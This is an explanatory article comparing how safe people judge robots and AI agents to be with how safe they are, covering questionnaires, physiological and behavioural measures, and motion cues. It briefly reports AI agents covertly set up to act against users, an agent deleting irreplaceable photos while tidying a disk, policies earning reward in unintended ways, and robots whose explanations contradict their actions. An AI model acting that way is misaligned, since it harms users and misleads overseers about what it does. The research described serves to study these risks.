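# Perceived and Actual Safety of Learned Robots and AI Agents

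## What it means for a robot or agent to be safe and to seem safe

Perceived safety is how safe a person judges or feels a machine to be. Actual safety is how low the probability and severity of harm from that machine are. The two can differ. People rely on perceived safety when they decide whether to stand beside a robot arm, board a driverless car, or give a software agent access to their email account, but whether anyone gets hurt depends on the actual risk. A software agent is an AI model that acts on a computer through tools, files, websites or messages.

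Driverless taxis have a good safety record, but many people are uneasy about riding in them. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that these cars had police-reportable crashes at a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas and years. Yet in a survey reported in Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026), 71% of US adults said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in one.

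A mock fire in Georgia showed the opposite error. According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), researchers asked 42 volunteers to follow a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. With some volunteers, the robot went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one, and with others it stopped and an experimenter told them it had broken down. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by. In the main experiment everyone followed it, including those who had seen it perform badly a few minutes earlier. A hidden researcher was steering the robot, so the experiment is evidence about people's trust and not about any robot's software.

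### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

A policy is the rule by which a robot or agent chooses its next action from what it observes. Engineers have long written policies for factory arms by hand, and another engineer can read such a policy to find out what the arm will do. A learned policy comes from training on data, rewards or human feedback, and is usually a neural network with a very large number of adjustable parameters. An engineer can tell very little about what the policy will do by reading those parameters. A run is one attempt by a policy at a task, from start to finish.

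In reinforcement learning, the designer writes a reward function, *r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), which gives a number for taking action *a* in state *s* and arriving in state *s*′. The policy starts out acting roughly at random. After each of many batches of runs, the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that actions leading to a higher total reward become more probable. Because the designer chooses only the reward and not the movements, the policy may collect the reward in a way the designer didn't anticipate.

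In learning from demonstrations, people perform the task, often by steering the robot remotely, while the system records what the robot sensed and what the person did. In the simplest version, training fits the policy to output the person's action for each observation. *Reinforcement Learning and Human-Robot Interaction*, a set of lecture slides by Linard from KTH in Stockholm, describes a less direct version, which assumes that the demonstrator was pursuing some unknown reward function and infers that function while allowing for human error. Either way, the policy has to extrapolate in situations that no demonstrator showed it, and people have no written rule to consult about what it will do.

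Developers therefore often add a safety filter, a component that blocks or corrects a policy's unsafe actions. In reinforcement learning it is often called a shield. A simple one might stop a robot arm whenever a person's hand comes within a set distance. A filter catches only the hazards it can recognise. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) call filters guardrails in their position paper, *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*. They distinguish guardrails that hand control to a person from those that steer the robot away from danger on their own. For a robot that does many kinds of work, they think an autonomous guardrail may need safety knowledge as broad as the robot's range of tasks, and nobody yet knows how to build such a guardrail.

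### What counts as safe

Nobody can observe actual safety directly because it is a matter of probabilities. Measured safety is an estimate of actual safety based on records or instruments, such as crashes per million miles, or a robot's distance from a person and its approach speed. Normative safety is compliance with the standards and practices meant to make a system safe.

Road engineers have worked with this last distinction for decades. Ezra Hauer, a highway safety researcher, used "nominal" safety to mean a road's compliance with design standards and "substantive" safety to mean its safety as shown by its long-term crash history. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Foundations of Road Safety* explains that a road can meet every standard and still have a high crash rate, or fail the standards and have few crashes. A road can also lose its nominal safety when the standards change,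 even if its crash record doesn't. The text adds that engineers often assume a link between a standard and safety where none exists. Similarly, a robot certified to a safety standard may not be safe in practice.

Linard illustrates the different kinds of safety with a car sensor. A carmaker adds the sensor to prevent collisions, which is the normative step. Comparing the number of accidents in cars with and without the sensor tests whether it worked. Drivers judge the system by other evidence, such as whether it raises needless alarms and whether it passes their own simple tests.

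Measured safety is always an estimate, because serious harm is rare and every record is finite. A policy that causes harm in one run out of a thousand, on average, will get through a hundred runs without an incident about nine times in ten, so a short record without incidents is weak evidence of safety. *Substantive Safety*, a text on highway engineering, requires a crash record long enough to give high confidence that it reflects the expected crash rate. FHWA compares a dangerous road that has had no crashes to a smoker not yet diagnosed with cancer. Engineers can partly make up for a short record by counting near misses, which are more frequent, but then they have to assume that near misses and crashes have the same causes.

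A safety record also depends on which incidents are counted. Teoh and colleagues read reports of incidents involving driverless cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They put 22% in the "yes" or "maybe" groups, but other readers might have judged differently. The choice of comparison also affects how safe a car appears. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, points out that the average for human drivers includes people who are tired, distracted or impaired, so a driverless car could beat the average and still do worse than an attentive driver. If the developer retrains the policy or deploys it in a city with snow, the old figure may no longer apply.

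Perceived safety depends on the person as much as on the machine, so it varies in ways that actual safety does not. *Integrating Perceptions* (2025) describes a safety model that adds a personal parameter, *ρ*, to physical measures such as distance and velocity to account for differences between individuals. In the paper's simulated rescues, people's roles affected how safe they felt, and those who played the casualty felt less safe with repeated exposure to the robot. Researchers mostly measure perceived safety with questionnaires.

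### When judgement and risk disagree

A machine can be safe or unsafe, and people can judge it safe or unsafe, which makes four combinations.

| | People judge it safe | People judge it unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **The machine is safe** | They use it and benefit | Undertrust: they refuse a useful system, or override it needlessly |
| **The machine is unsafe** | Overtrust: they rely on it and someone may get hurt | They stay away, and their caution protects them |

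Overtrust means relying on a system more than its actual safety warrants, and undertrust means relying on it less. Calibration is how closely people's judgments of a system's safety match its actual safety. The table is a simplification because risk and fear both come in degrees. For example, a car that crashes 68% less often than nearby human drivers still crashes sometimes.

The harm from overtrust is easier to see than the harm from undertrust. It can be an injury or, with a software agent, a leaked file or a bad decision, and it may fall on a bystander who never chose to rely on the machine. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do realistic work tasks with AI agents that the researchers had secretly set up to act against them. Only 8.6% noticed.

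Undertrust causes harm that accident reports don't record. Someone who refuses a safe machine usually does something else instead, which may be more dangerous. In *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security*, Schneier (2008) gives the example of people who drive because they are afraid of flying. Fear can also change the risk itself. FHWA describes pedestrians who distrust an intersection and cross in the middle of the block instead. The fear can also be harmful in its own right. In *Perceived Safety in Physical Human Robot Interaction*, Rubagotti, Tusseyeva and colleagues (2021) warn that the stress of working continually beside a robot that seems dangerous can damage a person's health, even if the robot never touches anyone. They therefore treat being safe and seeming safe as separate requirements that a robot must meet.

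There is no good figure for how often actual and perceived safety diverge in robots, but there is a rough one for roads. *Subjective and Objective Safety* (Sørensen and Mosslemi, 2009) assessed how 125 road-safety measures affect vulnerable road users such as cyclists and pedestrians. It rated 78 as improving both safety and the feeling of safety, and 25 as improving one but worsening the other. Many of these ratings come from theoretical reasoning rather than from asking road users, so the exact counts deserve little weight. They do suggest that safety and the feeling of safety usually change together, with a sizeable minority of exceptions.

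Schneier, writing about burglar alarms and counterterrorism, argues that the feeling and reality of security converge when people notice the difference between them. To notice it, people need enough good and bad examples to draw a conclusion, and not too much emotion. Burglaries are common enough for people in a town to learn whether an alarm works. Terrorist attacks are so rare that their absence proves little about the measures against them. For any one user, serious robot accidents seem closer to the terrorism case, because the user may see only hundreds of uneventful runs.

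Perceived safety can be compared only with measured safety, and either may be inaccurate, so a mismatch does not by itself show that the public is wrong. If the safety record is short or leaves out the kind of harm people worry about, their fear may reflect the actual risk more accurately than the statistic does.

### Trust and acceptance

Writers on robots often use "perceived safety", "trust", "comfort" and "acceptance" interchangeably. Rubagotti and colleagues reviewed 114 papers and found no unified terminology. They adopt a definition of perceived safety that covers both how much danger users perceive when interacting with a robot and how comfortable they are.

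Trust is broader than perceived safety. Trusting a robot not to hurt you is very close to perceived safety, but you can also trust a robot to finish its job. Someone might have no fear of a robot vacuum cleaner but doubt that it will clean under the sofa. A factory worker might trust a welding arm to make every joint correctly and still keep well out of its reach. Rubagotti and colleagues count trust as an aspect of perceived safety only when it means trust that the robot will not cause harm. If study participants are asked only "do you trust this robot?", readers can't tell which kind of trust was measured.

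Trust is also an attitude, while reliance is something people do. According to *Trust in automation* (2004), a widely cited review, trust guides reliance when a system is too complex, or its situation too unpredictable, for the user to understand it completely. Nearly everyone who uses a learned policy is in that position. But the connection is loose, and Linard warns students that people who say they would trust a system completely may not do so when the time comes.

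Acceptance is the willingness to use a system, and perceived safety is only one influence on it. The Car Technology Acceptance Model, a questionnaire that Linard recommends, has separate items for perceived safety, intention to use the system, anxiety, expected performance, effort and social influence. A passenger may turn down a driverless taxi because it is slow, even if they think it perfectly safe, or take one they think rather dangerous because no other car is available. The Pew Research Center asked about comfort, so some of the 71% may have had crashes in mind, while others may simply dislike the idea of an empty driver's seat.

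### Hazards that the motion does not show

Much of the research on perceived safety concerns machines with a narrow job, where the danger is that they will hit someone. Sinha and colleagues focus on generalist robots, which take an instruction in ordinary language, combine it with readings from cameras and other sensors, and act on it. A robot foundation model is the large learned policy that lets a robot carry out many such tasks. They say most of these models are trained for task performance and not for how people perceive the resulting behaviour. They give no count of models to support this, but it fits the way training works, since a reward for putting the dishes away doesn't depend on whether the person at the sink flinched.

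Roboticists have traditionally meant physical safety by "safety", and this can be defined formally. Let *x*ₜ be the physical state of the robot and its surroundings at time *t*, and let *F* be the set of unsafe states, for example all those in which the robot's arm presses on a person with more than a certain force. A run is physically safe if *x*ₜ never enters *F*. Because engineers can specify *F*, they have been able to develop controllers and filters with strong guarantees.

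A kitchen robot can stay out of *F* and still poison the household. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a robot to "clean the kitchen" and takes for granted that it will not mix bleach with ammonia, which would release toxic gas. Their other examples include serving peanuts to someone with an allergy, handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old and leaving a blanket on a space heater. They call avoiding such harms semantic safety, because the danger depends on what the objects are and what people will do with them, and nobody can list all the cases in advance. Their taxonomy places physical and semantic hazards on a single spectrum of contextual hazards, where the semantic ones depend more on context and tend to cause harm later.

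An observer can use a robot's speed, distance and sudden movements to help judge the chance of a collision, but not to identify the contents of two bottles. A robot could pour ammonia into a bucket of bleach slowly and smoothly, well away from everyone in the room, and look very safe. To recognize the danger, an observer would need to be watching at the time, read the labels and know that the two chemicals are dangerous to mix.

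Software agents have no physical motion for people to watch. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, tests for "locally plausible actions" that may advance the task while breaking a constraint that a safe agent would respect. For instance, an agent asked to free up disk space might delete a folder that holds the only copy of someone's photographs, though each step would look like ordinary tidying.

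Sinha and colleagues divide people's perception of a robot's safety into perception of its behaviour and perception of its internals. Under behaviour, they include legibility, which is how early an observer can tell from a robot's motion what it is going to do, and predictability, which is how well the motion matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. Both tend to make people feel safer, but they write that it is an open question whether foundation models can learn to produce such motion. They also see promise in robots that explain themselves in words or video, or ask when they are unsure.

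Perception of internals concerns the opacity of the model itself. A person may hesitate to use a robot because nobody can say what goes on inside its network, even if it has behaved faultlessly so far. Sinha and colleagues connect this with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out which patterns of activity in a network correspond to which concepts, and which of them produce a given behaviour. This research is at an early stage for robots, and it takes specialists to do it, so a householder would have to take their findings on trust.

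A robot's own explanations are easier to follow, but they may be wrong. Sinha and colleagues describe a failure they call reasoning-action misalignment, in which a robot produces a sensible plan and then acts against it, or does the right thing for the wrong internal reasons. An explanation from such a robot could make people feel safer without reducing the risk.

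## How perceived safety is measured

Researchers usually measure perceived safety with a questionnaire that people fill in after meeting a robot or watching a video of one. Some also record people's heart rate and sweating, observe their behavior, or give them a button to press while the robot moves.

### The Godspeed items

The most widely used questionnaire, Godspeed, comes from Bartneck, Croft and Kulic (2009), in *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety*. They wrote it for engineers who build robots and have little training in psychology. The safety part has only three items, on which people rate their emotional state from 1 to 5: "anxious" to "relaxed", "agitated" to "calm", and "quiescent" to "surprised".

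None of these words refers to the robot or to harm. Someone who arrives worried about an exam or is pleasantly surprised by the robot may score it as unsafe even if it is harmless. The scale is meant to cover both perceived danger and comfort, but its items mostly capture comfort.

The third pair also runs the opposite way from the other two. "Quiescent" means still, so a low number is the calm answer, and researchers have to reverse it before adding up the scores. Forgetting to do so shows up in Cronbach's alpha, the usual check on whether a set of items measures one thing:

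*α* = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − Σ*s*ᵢ²/*s*ₜ²)

Here *k* is the number of items, *s*ᵢ² is the variance of the scores on item *i*, and *s*ₜ² is the variance of the total score. When people who score high on one item also score high on the others, the variance of the total is much larger than the sum of the item variances, and *α* approaches 1. An item scored backwards offsets the others in the total, which lowers *α*. In *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), the safety items had an alpha of −0.27 before the researchers corrected the third item and 0.72 afterwards, just above the minimum of 0.7 that Bartneck and colleagues recommend. The researchers still left the safety scores out of their analysis because they thought the items were a poor fit for perceived safety. Alpha doesn't show whether items measure the intended concept, since answers to three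 questions about mood would also correlate with one another.

In *Godspeed scale* (2024), an entry in the HRI Scale Database, expert reviewers also rate the scale poorly, scoring it at 23% against guidelines for developing questionnaires. They note that its developers reported no factor analysis or test of validity, but accept that the items capture the concept as the developers defined it, a point the 2024 study disputed.

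Another questionnaire asks people to judge humanoid robots on 33 statements, such as whether the robot seems likely to go out of control. The HRI Scale Database's *Psychological Safety Scale* (2024) gives it a score of 54%, and the reviewers object that its developers never defined psychological safety. The Robotic Social Attributes Scale, which includes "scary" and "dangerous" among its discomfort items, scores 85 in the database, but it treats discomfort as one part of a robot's social character.

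### The Perceived Danger scale

Molan, McCurry and colleagues (2025), in *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale*, measure perceived danger rather than perceived safety. They argue that people seldom notice feeling safe until they begin to feel unsafe, so danger is easier to report. They define perceived danger as expecting harm from a real or imagined interaction.

They started with 22 questions. Online, 340 people each watched one of four videos and answered as if they were the person in it. In one video a robot touched a girl's cheeks, and in another a large robotic arm turned a seated person upside down and launched them out of the chair. The researchers used factor analysis, which finds groups of questions that people answer in similar ways, and kept the three strongest questions from each of four groups:

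- **Affective states:** how nervous, anxious and stressed the person felt.
- **Physical vulnerability:** how exposed they were to injury, how severe the injury might have been, and how likely the robot was to cause pain.
- **Ominousness:** how menacing, threatening and intimidating the robot was.
- **Cognitive readiness:** how alert, vigilant and cautious the person was.

People answer each question on a six-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely", and the average is their score.

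The four groups overlapped a good deal, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.81. Molan and colleagues therefore used a bifactor model, in which each answer reflects a general sense of danger plus something specific to its group. They tested the model on 159 new people and four new videos, and it fitted better than models with one factor or four separate factors. Alpha was 0.95. A related statistic, *ω*ₕ, was 0.86, meaning that an estimated 86% of the variation in total scores came from the general factor.

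They then compared the scale with Godspeed. One group of 104 people rated three videos on both scales and ranked them by danger, and another 124 did the same but ranked them by safety. The new scale predicted both rankings better. The comparison somewhat favoured it, though, because the researchers had used the same three videos, with other viewers, when choosing its questions, and because asking how threatening a robot is comes close to asking how dangerous it is. Godspeed also predicted the rankings better than chance, and its scores correlated with the new scale at about −0.7, so it can't be measuring only the mood people arrived in.

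To test the scale in person, the researchers had 21 people watch Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, fetch a screwdriver, walk towards them and drop it about a metre away. The average score was 2.09 when the robot walked at 0.5 metres per second and 2.37 when it walked at 2 metres per second. The researchers expected low scores like these because they had told everyone about the robot's fail-safes. *ω*ₕ fell to 0.67, which means that about a third of the variation in total scores came from something other than a general sense of danger, although 21 people are too few to estimate that figure precisely.

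The HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Danger Scale (PD)* (2025) gives the scale a score of 100% for how carefully researchers developed it. The database is hosted by George Mason University's psychology department, where two of the scale's authors work, but the score seems fair.

The three questions on physical vulnerability are probably more useful than the total score for checking calibration, because they cover the likelihood and severity of harm, which make up actual safety. People can be alert because a robot is interesting, or nervous while feeling sure that it won't touch them. The total also depends partly on what people already think of robots. In the video studies, people with more negative attitudes toward robots gave higher danger scores, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.55.

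### Comfort, control and trust

Some researchers have tried to identify the components of perceived safety by disrupting them one at a time. In *Do you feel safe with your robot?*, Akalin, Kristoffersson and Loutfi (2022) had 27 young adults play a quiz with Pepper, a humanoid robot 120 centimetres tall. An experimenter behind a one-way mirror controlled the robot's speech recognition. Each person played five rounds and after each one rated how safe they felt on an eight-item questionnaire.

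| What the robot did | What the researchers aimed to disturb | Mean perceived safety (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the quiz normally | Nothing | 3.70 |
| Belittled the player's answers | Comfort | 3.34 |
| Announced an error, slept for 30 seconds, then approached with an alarm sounding | Predictability | 3.54 |
| Came within about 0.6 metres and kept demanding an answer | Sense of control | 2.97 |
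| Stopped responding and marked correct answers wrong | Trust | 2.90 |

People felt least safe when the quiz robot misheard them, although that mistake can't injure anyone. The robot's approach with the alarm looks much more like a physical threat, but the drop in ratings was not statistically significant. Akalin and colleagues suggest that people forgave brief oddities that didn't affect the game.

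Another possible explanation is the questionnaire. Its items included "unreliable" to "reliable", "uncomfortable" to "comfortable" and "lack in control" to "in control", so a robot that malfunctioned would score lower on safety even if nobody feared it. These items overlap with trust, comfort and sense of control, which must also raise the study's correlations. As people's ratings changed from round to round, perceived safety correlated at 0.78 with comfort, 0.72 with sense of control and 0.67 with trust. The study has no such figure for predictability, because the researchers varied it but did not measure it with a separate questionnaire.

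They also tested whether a bad early experience has a lasting negative effect on perceived safety. Thirteen people experienced the alarm and the malfunction right after the normal round, and the other fourteen experienced them at the end. The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly, but groups this small would have revealed only a large effect. Ratings differed more clearly by gender and personality. Men's average rating was 3.67 and women's was 3.06, and people who scored higher on neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and other negative feelings, felt less safe.

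In interviews afterwards, many players said they couldn't tell whether the robot had failed or their English pronunciation was at fault. The researchers concluded that transparency matters too. *A Taxonomy of Factors Influencing Perceived Safety in Human–Robot Interaction* (Akalin, Kiselev and colleagues, 2023) later included it in a list of six factors: the context in which people use the robot, comfort, experience and familiarity, trust, sense of control, and predictability and transparency. In this taxonomy, a robot is predictable if people can tell what it will do next, and transparent if they understand what it is doing now and why. Both depend on the robot's physical, functional and social properties and on how it moves.

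The taxonomy is useful mainly as a list of what a study should record, because it does not weight the factors or specify which robot property affects which factor. For example, in one of the group's earlier studies, people commented that they would feel safer with a robot that looked for lost objects than with the same robot reminding them to take important medication. A robot's safety score therefore means little unless the reader knows what job the robot was doing and who rated it.

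### Signals from the body

Physiological measurements avoid some of these problems, because people can't easily control their heart rate or sweating. They can also record a reaction while it happens, whereas people fill in a questionnaire afterwards, when they may misremember or give the answer they think is expected. Rubagotti and colleagues found studies that recorded heart rate, breathing, eye movements, muscle activity and the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating.

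Most of these signals show how strongly someone is reacting (arousal), not whether the reaction is good or bad. Bartneck and colleagues point out that skin conductance and heart rate can't distinguish anger from joy. Rubagotti and colleagues describe how Kulić and Croft ran into this problem when they measured people near a moving industrial arm. A set of general rules estimated arousal fairly well but failed to distinguish pleasant feelings from unpleasant ones. The rules relied on the muscle that draws the eyebrows together, which had responded to unpleasant pictures in other studies but was little help when the stimulus was a robot. Statistical models fitted to each person did better, but they would require data from every user.

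Akalin and colleagues' quiz study tested whether a computer could infer the ratings from such signals. A wristband recorded skin conductance and the intervals between heartbeats, and a camera recorded faces. The researchers labelled each round "high" or "low" depending on whether the player rated it above or below their own average, then trained simple classifiers to predict the label. The best classifier was right 79% of the time using the wristband and 57% using facial expressions. With two possible labels, 57% is not much better than guessing, but the camera filmed from a corner and may have missed a lot.

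The 79% probably overstates the classifier's performance. The researchers dropped 11 of the 27 people because of poor signals. They computed the measurements over 60-second windows that advanced one second at a time, so neighbouring data points shared much of their signal. The paper describes the test set only as a quarter of the data. If the researchers drew it at random, the classifier could have done well by matching each test point to a training point from the same person a few seconds earlier. Predicting the ratings of people who were not in its training data would be a harder test.

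The order of the rounds also complicates the results, because the normal round always came first. It had the highest safety ratings but also the highest average heart rate, so treating a fast heartbeat as a sign of fear would suggest that people were most afraid in the round they rated safest. Heart rate then fell over the session as the novelty wore off, which means a classifier could learn to recognise the start of the session instead of the feeling of safety.

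Movement also limits physiological measurements. Muscle contractions disturb skin conductance, so it is hard to use while someone is working with a robot. Rubagotti and colleagues found that most studies with these measurements involved industrial arms, where people often sit still, and that none involved drones or mobile robots without arms.

### What people do

Distance is the most common behavioural measure. Researchers have a person approach a robot, or the robot approach the person, and record how much space the person keeps, assuming that people stand further from things that frighten them. Other researchers look for hesitation or slower walking.

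People also keep their distance for other reasons, such as politeness or a lack of room, and may come closer out of curiosity. Distance also shows how safe people feel only if they are free to move. The players in the quiz study had to stay seated, and one said she felt trapped when the robot came close because she couldn't back away. Only her comments showed her discomfort, and judged by distance alone, she would have seemed willing to have a robot 0.6 metres away.

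Other players' behaviour revealed things the rating scales did not. When the robot stopped responding, some pressed the button on the wristband, hoping it would control the robot, and one pressed it seven times. Physiological measurements also sometimes detect mental strain that people do not report, as in a study of assembly work by Arai and others that Akalin and colleagues cite.

Most of the evidence that people's answers differ from their behavior is indirect. Linard also warns that people who say they trust a system may not act on that trust. Behavior alone is hard to interpret. In the mock fire in Georgia, people might have followed the robot because they felt safe with it or because they saw smoke and had no better idea. A direct test would ask people how safe a robot is, then let the same people choose how close to stand to it, or whether to rely on it when a mistake would have consequences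 for them.

Measuring perceived safety with a handheld device falls somewhere between using a questionnaire and observing behavior. In some studies of automated vehicles, pedestrians hold down a button for as long as they feel safe to cross, and passengers give similar continuous reports. This shows when a feeling changes, which a questionnaire at the end can't. But it still relies on people to report their feelings, and someone too busy watching a vehicle to release the button may appear unafraid.

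### Real, virtual and overhead views

Heavy machines are difficult to study without putting people in danger, so many researchers use virtual reality, but people may not feel the same way in a headset. *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs* (Howey, Schreiter and colleagues, 2026) compared real and virtual encounters with automated guided vehicles (AGVs), which carry goods around factories and warehouses. Ten assembly and logistics workers at a forklift manufacturer in Hamburg stood still while a large vehicle drove towards them and swerved past on a wide, medium or close path, both on a real floor and in a virtual copy of it.

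The workers squeezed a trigger harder the more threatened they felt. The total threat over a run is the area under the pressure curve, ∫*T*(*s*) d*s*, where *T*(*s*) is the trigger pressure, from 0 to 1, when the vehicle has travelled a distance *s*. On the close path, this area averaged 2.0 in the real encounter and 3.5 in virtual reality. Workers also held the trigger longer in virtual reality, 6.4 seconds compared with 3.8. On the other two paths, the areas were small and nearly the same in both settings.

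After each run, the workers rated the manoeuvre on a five-point scale from "much too unsafe" to "much safer than necessary". They rated virtual runs 0.7 points lower on average than real ones. In both settings, ratings rose from the close path to the wide one. For the wide path, the median was 3 in virtual reality and 4 on the real floor. An engineer who relied on the virtual ratings might make the vehicle swerve further than workers need, but would still rank the paths correctly.

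These numbers are only a rough guide, because they come from ten people and the standard deviations are about as large as the averages. The direction of the difference does match the comments of the workers, who tended to find the virtual vehicle closer and faster. Three of them felt less safe in virtual reality despite knowing that nothing there could hit them. Their questionnaire answers could therefore differ depending on whether the questions were about how safe they felt or whether they believed they were in danger.

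The viewpoint from which people watch a robot also matters. Developers often judge a robot's movement through a crowd from overhead, because simulators show it that way. *Point of View* (Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) used virtual reality to show 24 people the same robot trajectories from overhead, through the eyes of the nearest pedestrian, whom the robot passed at 0.95 metres, and through the eyes of one 2.53 metres away. Participants rated how sociable and how disturbing the robot was, using words such as "scary" and "creepy". The disturbance items come close to a safety scale but are not one.

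Averaged over the three versions of the robot's behaviour, disturbance on the seven-point scale was about 2.3 from overhead, 2.7 from the nearest pedestrian's position and 2.2 from further away. The nearest view was significantly more disturbing than the other two, but its sociability ratings did not differ significantly from those of the overhead view. Measuring only sociability from overhead would therefore have missed the extra disturbance from the nearest pedestrian's position. The effect is modest, and even the nearest view scored well below the middle of the scale, so the robot did not frighten many people.

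### Language models as raters

Recruiting people is slow, so some researchers have tried language models in their place. In *Robots in the City*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with 18 generated images of Seoul streets by day and by night. Each street appeared without a robot, with a small delivery robot, or with a humanoid. Two models that accept images, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma4-26B, chose the safer-looking image from each pair while playing 500 invented people with different ages, incomes and occupations. The researchers gave the same pairs to 25 real people and compared their choices with those of invented people of the same gender and age group.

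| Choice | People | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot over no robot | 59% | 53% | 48% |
| Humanoid over no robot | 28% | 13% | 37% |
| Humanoid over delivery robot | 24% | 4% | 7% |

Like most people, the models generally rejected the humanoid. They were much more one-sided than people when choosing between the two robots. All three groups chose robots more often at night, but the increase was larger for Gemma than for people. Gemma chose the humanoid over a street without a robot 8% of the time by day and 65% at night, compared with 19% and 37% for people.

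The close figures for the delivery robot are less impressive than they look, because a model choosing at random would score 50%. When the researchers repeated that comparison with the images swapped, Qwen made the same choice only 52% of the time and Gemma 61%. The models were consistent mainly when one option was clearly ahead.

Adding 500 invented people doesn't make up for surveying only 25 real ones. In both models, older invented people were less likely to choose the delivery robot. That sounds plausible, but nobody can check it against this survey because all the respondents were in their twenties, thirties or fifties. The sample is also small enough that the human percentages are uncertain.

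Jang and colleagues asked which place looked safer, which is a different question from whether the robot is safe. Some respondents worried that the humanoid would malfunction, while others thought a robot would give them something to rely on in a dark street. A person who considered the robot slightly dangerous could still choose the street with the robot because they were more afraid of being alone.

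## What in a robot's motion makes people feel safe

People near a robot judge its safety largely by how fast it moves, how close it comes, what path it takes and what posture it holds. Some of these cues indicate physical danger. A robot's kinetic energy is ½*mv*², where *m* is its mass and *v* its speed, and the distance it needs to stop is *v*²/2*a*, where *a* is the deceleration its brakes can produce. Doubling the speed therefore quadruples both. Other cues, such as a lowered head, may change how people feel without making a collision less likely or less severe.

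### Speed

One of the larger experiments on speed is *Perceived safety during human-robot interaction with an autonomous mobile robot* (Haney, Ammons and Choi, 2026), from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. In it, 56 adults loaded boxes onto a virtual warehouse robot in a room with images projected on three walls and the floor. The person and the robot travelled to a loading point, either down a straight aisle or on a curved route round the end of a shelving unit. Each person did 18 trials, one for each combination of three speeds, three shelf heights and the two routes. After each trial they rated their fear and surprise from 1 ("never") to 6 ("very much").

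| Robot's speed | Fear, straight | Fear, curved | Surprise, straight | Surprise, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.23 | 1.32 |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.22 | 1.31 |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.05 | 1.29 | 1.28 | 1.72 |

On the straight aisle, tripling the robot's speed barely changed people's fear and surprise, although a real robot would have needed nine times the distance to stop. On the curved route, fear and surprise both rose with the fastest robot. Haney and colleagues think the results differed because people could see the robot better on the straight aisle. A fast robot that comes into view late also leaves a person the least time to step aside, so in this respect the ratings followed physical risk.

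The increases are small, though, and even the highest fear rating is close to the bottom of the scale. The researchers think fear stayed low throughout because a projected robot can't hit anyone. So the experiment doesn't show that workers would ignore the speed of a real robot in a straight aisle.

People also seem to react only mildly to the speed of real robots, at least in a laboratory. In Molan and colleagues' test with Spot, the faster walk had sixteen times the kinetic energy of the slower one, but the average danger score was only 0.28 higher, perhaps because people knew about the fail-safes.

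People do not always prefer the slowest robot. Oechsner, Leusmann and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Perceived Danger on Proxemics in Human-Robot Object Handovers*, describe an experiment by Neggers and others in which a robot drove past people at speeds from 35 to 170 centimetres per second. People were most comfortable with 80, except when the robot passed only 60 centimetres away, when they preferred the slowest speed. They probably disliked a slow robot because they had to wait for it. Haney and colleagues similarly found that trust on the curved route was highest at the middle speed. People thought the robot was less reliable and less consistent when it went slower or faster.

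A robot can also make a bad impression by slowing down at the wrong moment. In *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction* (2026), a study of manufacturing robots, people rated a robot as more hesitant, weaker and rougher when it decelerated while moving out of their way. Braking near a person reduces the energy of any collision, so at low speeds comfort and trust can fall while physical risk is still falling. A questionnaire that mixes comfort with safety will make a slow robot look more dangerous than it is.

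### Distance and the timing of a swerve

People usually feel more comfortable when a robot passes farther away. *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human* reports two experiments in which a humanoid robot and a non-humanoid one drove past people at various distances and on different sides. Comfort rose with distance, but the comfortable zone around a person was not a circle, so the same distance can feel different depending on where the robot passes.

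When a robot starts to move aside seems to matter as much as the gap it leaves. Howey and colleagues exposed ten workers to large factory vehicles, and the workers named the timing and the gap as their main sources of discomfort. They preferred a medium gap to the side and a swerve that started early and calmly, even though they had rated the widest path the safest.

*Look Further* (2026) gives rough figures for how early a delivery robot in a residential building should move aside. In a pilot study, the researchers steered the robot towards ten people in a straight corridor. People felt less safe when it avoided them abruptly at a distance of 2 or 4 metres. They preferred an earlier sideways shift, but 6 metres still felt uncomfortably close and 10 metres confused some of them. The researchers settled on 8 metres, though with so few people, that figure is only a starting point for one robot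 in one kind of corridor.

Until a robot swerves, the person in front of it can't tell whether it has detected them. At one metre per second, a robot takes six seconds to go from 8 metres away to 2, and during that time a robot that plans to swerve late looks the same as one with a broken sensor. Fraune and Knepper, in *But where are you going*, combined five studies at a large warehouse and found that workers cared most about how robots moved, including whether they moved consistently, kept their distance, gave people priority and indicated when they had sensed someone.

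It is reasonable to feel uneasy when a robot swerves late, even if it would have avoided the person every time. An early swerve leaves more room for error if the person steps sideways or the robot initially misjudged their position. Extra distance adds less safety once the robot is well outside its stopping distance, but people may keep feeling safer as the gap grows.

### What the robot is carrying

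Oechsner and colleagues let 48 people choose how fast a robot arm approached them and how close it stopped. The arm hung from a ceiling rail in a laboratory set up as a home kitchen, and it brought them objects. Each person adjusted the speed and distance with two sliders and repeated the approach until it felt comfortable. They pressed a button on the arm instead of taking the object, so that every approach ended the same way.

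The nine objects ranged from a sponge to a chef's knife. Each had a perceived danger score *d* between 0 and 100, which came from an earlier online survey. Straight lines fitted the results well:

preferred speed (cm/s) = 73.3 − 0.105*d*

preferred stopping distance (cm) = 15.2 + 0.144*d*

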